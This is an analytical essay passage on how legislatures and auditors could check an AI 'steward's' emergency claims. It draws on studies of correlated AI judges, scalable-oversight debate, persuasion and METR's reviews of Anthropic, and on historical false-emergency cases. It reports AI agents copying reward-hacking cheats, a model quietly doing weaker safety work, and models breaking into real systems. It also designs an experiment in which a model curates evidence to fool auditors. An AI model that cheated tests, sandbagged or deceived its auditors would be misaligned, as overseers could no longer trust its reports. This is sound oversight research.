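In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much evidence a panel's agreement provides by giving 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

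By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

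People did better on this measure. Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the same data and found that the panels were worth four to six independent votes. The comparison favours people somewhat, because other people's answers also determined what counted as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten AI judges was worth 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the wording of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

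At Kohli's correlation, three auditors provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. By a rough estimate, this would cut the likelihood ratio in the earlier three-auditor example from 857 to about 44, and the chance that a confirmed crisis is real from 99.6% to 92%, which might well be enough for a legislature.

As in that example, error rates from honest mistakes are weak evidence about deliberate deception. A steward that could test claims on similar models would search for a false one that they all accepted. Kohli's panel gave the same wrong answer to only 3% of the questions, but an adversary that could find those questions in advance would fool the whole panel every time it used one.

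### Auditors that see each other's work

The models in those comparisons answered separately, but a commission's auditors might share a file of findings, and one auditor's conduct could then spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task). Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were forbidden to write code to fit a particular test, and any agent that could not finish the task had to stop and explain why.

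Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% did. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

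Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Switching to a new agent also reduced the effect. When the same agent continued in one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When new agents took over with only the previous agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This partly supports Drexler's advice to use a new copy of an AI, without memories, for each question.

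An auditor might cheat by confirming a claim after reading only the steward's summary. If the commission published that verdict as satisfactory, later auditors might do the same. The commission could reduce this risk by collecting every verdict before showing any, and by testing a sample of the work before accepting it. Vaid's agents could pass the faulty test only by breaking the rule, so the experiments are better evidence of how a bad example spreads under pressure than of how often an auditor would set one.

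Teams can also do worse without any agent cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the available data, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

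With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A good score for a single auditor may therefore not mean that a team of them would do well.

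Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often. When they found that it harmed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

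Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This combination brought the teams close to single-agent results in nearly every case.

A commission that gave each part of a crisis claim to a different auditor could have the same problem. The auditor identifying a virus might notice that every sample came from one laboratory run by the steward, but leave this out of its report because another auditor was investigating the virus's origin. Making one auditor responsible for the whole claim should help, but the steward would then know which auditor was most worth misleading. To prevent this, the commission could choose that auditor by lot after the steward had submitted its evidence.

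Commissions also cannot assume that an AI auditor will make a full effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did weaker work on some safety tasks and did not disclose this.

### A weaker judge between stronger debaters

If people cannot rely on a vote among auditors, they could instead judge a debate between two of them. Early results for debate depended heavily on what the judge could see. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Without help, people were right 60% of the time and weaker AI judges 48%. After a debate between two stronger models, people were right 88% of the time and the AI judges 76%.

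The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges therefore had some evidence that neither side could forge, much as a commission would if it ran its own sensors.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, in "On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" (2024). Judges did better after hearing a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone.

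In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a growing gap in ability affects oversight. Language models played the overseer or its opponent in four games. The overseer had to find the killer in the party game Mafia, pick the right side of a debate, spot malicious code hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played wargame. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

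They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% with hidden code and 9% in the wargame. These estimates already allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. The estimated success rates were lower for even stronger systems.

Debate looks better in this comparison than it should, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The underlying trend is more encouraging, because on three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result, since a debate sets the debaters against each other. They also assumed that both debaters would try to win, which critics of rival auditors dispute.

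Newer experiments give a less hopeful picture of human judges than the hidden-story result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate improved accuracy, but a single adviser arguing for one answer did not.

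| Task | Judge | Right without debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story | People | 60% | 88% |
| Questions about a hidden story | Weaker AI | 48% | 76% |
| Scientific and technological claims | People | 41% | 58% |
| Scientific and technological claims | Groups of people, with weighted votes | 46% | 65% |
| Scientific and technological claims | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
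| Scientific and technological claims | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but most of the AI judges gained little or nothing from debate. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Diversity may therefore be worth having even if it removes only some shared errors.

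People who are right 58% of the time would be of little use to a legislature. If they err equally often in both directions, their confirmation has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises the probability of a crisis claim from 21% to only 26%. At the 88% accuracy of the hidden-story experiment, it would raise the probability to 66%. Verified quotations probably explain some of the gap between the two experiments, since judges in the newer one had to rely on the debaters' word, but they may not explain all of it because the experiments also differ in other ways.

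Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. Debate beat a single adviser in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones.

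Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge checked far less once a critic joined, and treated the objection itself as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a commission could test both conditions with few resources on its own critics and judges before it needed them.

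Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in this experiment, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. A single critique would be useful in the last week of a mandate, when nobody has time for several rounds. The result probably applies less well to disputes like the earlier one over infections in Porto, where each reply narrows the argument until it reaches a fact the judge can check.

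### Persuasive advocates

A capable steward might win a dispute by being persuasive, whether or not its claims are true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

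The AI's advantage seemed to come from giving more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also change what people do, which matters if they are legislators about to vote.

A steward's appeal just before the vote could therefore carry more weight than its evidence deserves. A legislature could set a short limit on the steward's submissions and require a few days between the last one and the vote. The limit would also leave an honest steward less room to explain a complicated case.

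The persuasion results are a stronger argument against letting the steward address legislators alone than against debate. In a debate, the rival can be just as persuasive, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when both debaters' arguments were selected and refined to be more persuasive. This is reassuring only if the rival is about as capable as the steward and tries to expose it.

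### An experiment closer to a crisis claim

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and the gaps in ability are small compared with the one between a steward and its auditors. Researchers know the right answer in most of the tasks, which lets them score the judges but also favours questions with clear answers. The biggest difference from a real dispute is that the researchers usually choose the questions, while a steward would choose which crisis to claim and which records to show.

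A more direct experiment would have a strong model select the evidence for a crisis claim, and compare auditors that have their own data with auditors that do not. It could work like this:

1. Researchers build a simulation of a country with 100 towns, each with hospital admissions, pharmacy sales, sewage tests and death records. They run it 400 times, with a dangerous epidemic in half of the runs and only ordinary illness in the rest.
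2. A strong model plays the steward. It sees every record and selects 50 of them to support a request for emergency powers. It scores a point whenever the auditors confirm an epidemic, real or not. In the first round it may leave records out but may not alter them.
3. Some auditors see only the steward's selection. Others also receive all the records from ten towns, which the researchers draw at random after the steward has made its selection.
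4. Within each group, some auditors are copies of the steward's model, some are models from other developers, and some are people. They work separately and give a probability that the epidemic is real.

The design separates the effect of independent data from the effect of independent judgement. If models from other developers caught false epidemics that copies of the steward's model missed, even without data of their own, that would support using rival AIs. If most of the improvement in detection came from the data from the ten random towns, money would be better spent on sensors than on more auditors.

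Suppose every group confirms 95% of the real epidemics, but auditors without their own data also confirm 60% of the false ones, while auditors with their own data confirm 15%. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 from the first group and 6.3 from the second. If a crisis claim had a 21% probability of being true, a confirmation would raise that to 29% or about 63%, respectively. With 200 false epidemics, chance alone would shift a measured rate of 60% by about seven percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily detect this difference. It could not show that auditors were nearly perfect, because a group that confirmed none of the 200 might still have a true error rate of 1.5%.

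The researchers should then repeat the experiment with the same auditors but stewards of varying ability. Sceptics would expect the likelihood ratio to fall towards 1 as the steward became more capable, even for auditors with their own data. Supporters of human-run sensors would expect the ratio to level off well above 1. Either trend would be useful evidence, but extending it to a superintelligence would still be a guess.

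A second round could let the steward falsify records in any number of towns before it knew which ten the auditors would receive. A third could also let it influence the draw. Comparing the rounds would show how much the auditors' success depended on genuine records and how much on a random draw the steward could not predict.

The model playing the steward might not try its hardest, which would make the auditors look better than they were. A team of people should therefore prepare selections for the same runs. If their false epidemics fooled the auditors more often than the model's did, the researchers would know they had not yet tested the auditors against a strong opponent. The auditors might also recognise the simulation and become unusually suspicious. Mixing in records from real epidemics and ordinary flu seasons, with names and dates changed, would make the simulation harder to recognise.

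## How outside checks on emergency claims have worked in practice

Experiments can measure how often a verifier is right, but in a real emergency a correct verdict may come too late, or those in power may ignore it. Governments have often claimed an emergency to justify war or wider powers, and outsiders have sometimes tested the claim. More recently, outsiders have begun to test AI companies' claims about their own systems.

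### The explosion at Mukden

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off a small bomb beside a railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers. A Japanese company ran the line, and the officers belonged to the troops who guarded it. The Japanese army took Mukden by the next day and most of Manchuria within five months.

China appealed to the League of Nations three days after the explosion. In December the League decided to send a five-member commission from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, led by the British peer Lord Lytton. The commission reached Manchuria in April 1932, and the League published its report in October, just over a year after the explosion. By then Japan had set up and recognised a new state, Manchukuo.

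The Japanese army controlled the site and could reach most of the witnesses. Police kept many Chinese people away from the commission, so its members held some interviews in secret. The army guarded the mail less closely than the commission's hotels, and the members also received 1,548 letters from farmers, traders, students and other residents, all but two of them hostile to the new government.

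The commission never established who had planted the bomb, but it learned that a southbound train had reached Mukden on time shortly after the explosion, so the damage to the line could not have been serious. It concluded that the army's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence, though it allowed that officers on the spot might have believed they were. Whoever had caused the explosion, the danger was too small to justify the response. If the origin of a steward's crisis were too hard to trace in time, an inquiry might likewise reject the claim because the danger did not justify the response.

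The League's Assembly adopted the commission's findings in February 1933 by 42 votes to 1. Japan voted against, left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945. Most countries refused to recognise Manchukuo, but none sent troops to reverse the conquest. Witnesses described the plot at the trial of Japan's wartime leaders after 1945, and one of the plotters, Tadashi Hanaya, published his account in 1956.

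### Three days in August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, which had not happened.

Within hours, the commander on the scene, John Herrick, cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes the same day. On 7 August, Congress authorised him to use force in South-East Asia. The House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 after about forty minutes of debate, and the Senate voted 88 to 2.

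Congress had no ships or listening posts of its own in the Gulf, so it relied on testimony from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who presented the attack as certain and did not pass on Herrick's doubts. His strongest evidence was a set of intercepted North Vietnamese messages. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), re-examined the intercepts in "Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish", a secret study that the agency released in 2005. He found that analysts had made an honest mistake, and that officials then left most of the contrary intercepts out of their reports to cover it up. He found no sign that the White House had told them to.

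So McNamara may have believed much of what he told Congress. A steward could be in a similar position if one of its parts filtered the evidence before the rest received it. Asking for all the intercepts, with the times operators recorded them, might have exposed the error, but asking whether McNamara was sincere would not have.

An officer at the Pentagon told Senator Wayne Morse to ask for the *Maddox*'s log, but Morse could not get it in time to persuade other senators to vote against the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. He was one of the two who voted no. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, after more than 40,000 Americans had died in the Vietnam War.

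### Inspectors in Iraq

Inspectors had much better access in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The United States and Britain claimed that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back. Hans Blix's team looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work.

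The inspectors could go where they liked, take samples and test the tips that Western intelligence services gave them. Two of those tests went badly for the claimants:

- One informant, code-named Curveball, had described trucks carrying germ-weapon equipment in and out of a warehouse near Baghdad. In *Curveball* (2007), the journalist Bob Drogin describes how inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found a wall where the trucks were supposed to pass.
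- ElBaradei's staff received letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. They soon established that the letters were forgeries, partly because one had the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date.

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix was more guarded. Iraq had not accounted for some of the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made, and he said checking the rest would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later. An American-led survey concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed almost all of them in 1991.

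A reasonable person could still have been unsure in March 2003. Suppose someone was 80% confident before the inspections that Iraq had an active programme, and thought that nearly four months of inspections had a 70% chance of exposing one. Finding nothing should have lowered that confidence to about 55%. If inspectors had then searched for the same length of time, with the same chance of success, and still found nothing, it would have fallen to about 26%. The inspectors had not disproved the claim when the invasion ended their work, but more time would probably have made the answer much clearer.

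The Iraq inspections tested American and British claims about another country's territory, so Washington and London did not control what the inspectors saw, although they did choose which tips to share. They also tried to find out what Security Council delegations were thinking before a vote. In March 2003 *The Observer* published a memo, leaked by the British intelligence translator Katharine Gun, in which the NSA asked Britain to help spy on those delegations. The Council never approved the invasion. The United States and Britain went ahead under their own reading of earlier resolutions, so a verdict against them could not have stopped them, though it could have embarrassed them.

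### What judges examine

Courts can sometimes stop a government, but judges often avoid asking whether an emergency exists. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president restrict foreign trade and finance to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 President Donald Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and used the act to impose tariffs, including at least 10% on imports from every trading partner.

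In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended those tariffs by holding that the power to "regulate" imports under the act does not include the power to tax them. The Court described the two declared emergencies but did not decide whether either was real. Challengers had an obvious argument that the trade deficits were not unusual, since Trump's own order had called them "large and persistent", but the Court did not need it to reach its decision.

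In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, one of the lower courts, came closer to the facts by ruling on whether the emergency powers addressed the danger. It found that the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking did not "deal with" it, because they only put pressure on foreign governments. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds.

The court ruled on the tariffs about a year after the first ones were imposed. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*, and the ruling left open whether or how the government should repay it. If an AI governing system imposed quarantine or surveillance for a year before a ruling, repayment could not undo it.

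British judges have accepted a government's claim of an emergency while rejecting its response. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. To do this, Britain had to declare an emergency threatening the life of the nation. In the *Belmarsh* case of December 2004, eight of nine judges in the House of Lords accepted that declaration, some of them with doubts. But most of the judges found the detentions disproportionate, because the government left British suspects who posed a similar danger free. Parliament replaced the detentions with restrictions on suspects in March 2005.

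The government also had secret evidence in that case. A lower tribunal had seen it, but the government's lawyer declined to ask the Lords to read it. Lord Bingham inferred from this that the secret files strengthened the public evidence without changing its character. He treated the government's choice of what to show as evidence, and a court could do the same with a steward that withheld its records.

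Some courts do examine whether a claimed emergency existed. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, citing obstruction by the opposition and a threat from what he called anti-state forces. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law less than three hours after he announced it. The constitution required him to comply, and he lifted martial law before dawn. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office. It held that the kind of emergency the constitution requires for martial law had not existed, and that neither political deadlock nor suspicions of election fraud justified calling out troops.

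In October 2025 the US district judge Karin Immergut tested a similar claim, that unrest in Portland, Oregon, required sending in the National Guard. She compared the president's description of the city with police records, which mostly described small protests. The law required her to defer heavily to his judgement, but she found it "simply untethered to the facts". A panel of appeal judges sided with the government, but the wider court soon voted to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision.

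The Korean and American judges who examined the facts could check the claim against independent evidence. Anyone in Seoul could see that there was no war, and Portland's police, who did not work for the president, could give their own account of conditions there. In *Belmarsh*, the judges knew about the danger mainly from the government that asserted it, and they largely deferred. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that judges are more willing to examine a crisis claim when they have a source of facts besides the claimant.

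Judges who cannot assess a steward's evidence could still do what the Supreme Court did and read the mandate. They could stop a steward from controlling laboratories if the mandate gave it no such power. Reading the mandate would help little at renewal if it plainly allowed an extension during a crisis, because the only question left would be whether the crisis was real.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

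In "Autocratization by Decree" (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney looked beyond famous cases and compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They measured democratic decline with ratings of each country's political institutions and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

The increase is relative, so its importance depends on the starting risk. If a democracy has a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise the chance to 7% in an emergency year. Democracies would still avoid a decline in 93 out of 100 such years.

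The study cannot establish that the emergencies caused the decline. Governments declare emergencies during wars, riots and financial crises, which can damage democracy by themselves. Suppose severe unrest raises the yearly risk of decline from 4% to 10%, half of all emergency years have such unrest, and almost no other years do. Emergency years would then have an average risk of 7%, compared with about 4% in other years, even if declaring an emergency did no harm. Researchers can adjust for such causes only if they have measured them. Leaders who already want to weaken a legislature may also be more likely to declare an emergency, and their intentions are hard to measure.

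Lührmann and Rooney also did not separate true emergencies from false ones, so their result doesn't show how often leaders invent a crisis. For somebody designing a steward's mandate, it mainly supports caution about the sixty-day grants of power discussed earlier. Those grants looked low-risk because the calculation assumed that needless powers did little harm over so short a time. If emergency rule itself makes it harder to return to normal, the harm is greater than the calculation assumed.

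In "Pandemic backsliding" (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues compared 144 countries during COVID-19 and found no link between violations of democratic standards, such as censoring the press, and lower death rates. The comparison is rough because countries counted deaths differently, but it gives no support to the idea that controlling the virus required violating these standards.

### An auditor inside an AI company

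AI companies usually claim that a danger is low enough for them to carry on, whereas an AI governing system that claims a crisis has an incentive to overstate the danger. But the companies' auditors face a similar problem to anyone checking such a system, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the part about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

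METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. It considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

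The withheld material therefore did not change the verdict, but it weakened one of the reasons for it. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the right conclusion about the models of summer 2026 and then trusted the same monitoring too much with a later, more capable model.

A second assessment, in November, involved deeper access to the company. Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR used non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR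 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see roughly what was missing.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private wording of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to two. The case resembles the earlier example of a steward that reports 12% when its best estimate is 7%, though Anthropic's wording was much closer to its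 own estimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models could plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An early warning is less useful when outsiders confirm it nearly four months later.

Preparing files for an auditor can uncover evidence before the auditor reads them. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' hacking tests for cases where a model had broken into a real computer system, and it disclosed three such cases in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff who were assembling files to share with METR then found transcripts the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

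In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and also found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

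The objection is right about METR's position, and it would apply more strongly to an auditor that depended on a steward. It is weaker as a criticism of METR's findings so far. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is some evidence of independent judgement. However, METR criticized methods most harshly, and it agreed with the company each time on the main question of how high the risk was.

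### A secret flaw in cryptography

In December 2026, the public had to judge a warning it could not check. On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate speed-up in the move to quantum-resistant encryption, citing discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to it. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

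Official statements differed on the size of the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, issued jointly with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the flaws were serious but still hard to exploit. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity, while the price of bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose sharply.

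Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. He too saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed Whitehouse's agency, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

The evidence had therefore passed from the companies to the US government and then to Britain. How much the British confirmation adds depends on what the briefing contained, which the public could not tell from the statement. If the briefing included the mathematics, the agency's own cryptographers could have checked every step, and a proof is no less valid when an interested party supplies it. If it was only a description, Whitehouse was mostly passing on the NSA's opinion.

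There were other reasons to believe the companies. They compete with each other, and each had found separate weaknesses, although their models may share methods and blind spots. They were also acting on the warning by moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, years sooner than planned. If they had made up the flaw, they would have had to pay for a rushed and pointless migration. But the announcement also advertised how capable their unreleased models were, which both companies may have wanted.

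On the Monday of the same week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era and published the papers. Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. By contrast, nobody outside a small circle could assess the secret flaws, because the companies withheld the details. They had a good reason to do so, since publishing the flaws would have helped criminals. A steward with a real warning about encryption would have the same reason for secrecy.

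The verifiers could partly remedy this by giving the companies the key-breaking test described earlier, but with short keys, which the companies would have to break faster than any published method could. This might reveal even a flaw that was still impractical to exploit against full-sized keys. The verifiers could also lengthen the keys slightly each time to estimate how quickly the attack became harder.

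### Good evidence, late verdicts and weak powers

| Claim | Main source of the verifier's evidence | Time to a verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese attack on the railway, 1931 | The claimant, China and local residents | Just over a year | Japan kept Manchuria |
| Second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | The claimant | Three days | Congress authorised war |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002–2003 | The inspectors' own visits | Unfinished after nearly four months | The claimants invaded |
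| Terrorist emergency in Britain, 2001 | Mostly the claimant | Three years | Parliament replaced the detentions |
| Need for martial law in South Korea, 2024 | Events anyone could see | Under three hours in parliament | The president backed down |
| Emergencies behind US tariffs, 2025 | None, as the Court did not test them | About a year | The tariffs ended |
| Low risk from Anthropic's models, August 2026 | The claimant | About two months | METR agreed, with reservations |
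| Flaws in cryptography, December 2026 | The claimants, through the NSA | Days after the public warning | Companies sped up their migration |

In Manchuria and Iraq, the verifiers had good reasons to doubt the claims but could not make anyone act on their doubts. Congress in 1964 could have said no, but it had only the claimant's account to go on. South Korea's legislators could see the facts clearly, and the constitution made their vote binding. Their check worked in one night, even though the president commanded the army, partly because many soldiers were slow to use force.

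The South Korean vote would have been much harder if the claimed danger had been hidden. If the president had announced a plot that only his intelligence service knew about, legislators would have been closer to the position of Congress in 1964. None of these cases had a verifier that was well informed about a hidden danger, quick, and able to stop the claimant. The officers who dismissed the missile alarms of 1979 and 1983 were quick, but they were checking their own side's instruments and nobody was trying to deceive them.

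These cases are also a biased sample. Historians know that officers staged the Mukden explosion because participants eventually talked and left records, but invented emergencies that were never exposed can't be counted. Some governments may also have avoided making false claims because they expected inspectors or judges to catch them, and those successes are missing from the sample too.

### Why a steward would be a harder case

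People who invent a crisis need help from others, any of whom could reveal the truth. Suppose fifty people know that a crisis is false and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one will talk is 64% in the first year and 99% within five years. A steward that needed the help of only two technicians would have an 18% chance of exposure over five years, and one that needed nobody would have no human accomplice who could expose it. Even when humans make the false claim, leaks often fail to stop the harm in time. The memo Gun leaked appeared before the war in Iraq but did not prevent it, and the Tonkin intercepts stayed secret for decades.

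Human governments also have rivals with their own spies, satellites and newspapers. China could dispute Japan's account of the Mukden incident before the League of Nations, and several members of the Security Council could use their own intelligence services to assess the claims about Iraq. A steward that prevented other superintelligences from arising would face no opponent of similar ability, unless its founders had protected one.

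The people who made these claims were also no cleverer than the people checking them. Whoever forged the Niger letters did not check when the minister had been in office. The plotters at Mukden used a bomb so small that the next train ran on time. A steward would probably make neither mistake, so the rate at which inspectors have caught human frauds is a poor estimate of how often they would catch a steward's. Lessons about slow verdicts and powerless verifiers should apply better to a steward, because they concern what people did with the evidence they had.

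A steward might be easier to check than a government in one respect. It can leave a more detailed record of its work than human officials do, and investigators can rerun a copy of it on the same case. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar or greater severity. The first stage of the search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for human staff to read, so the company had Claude review them.
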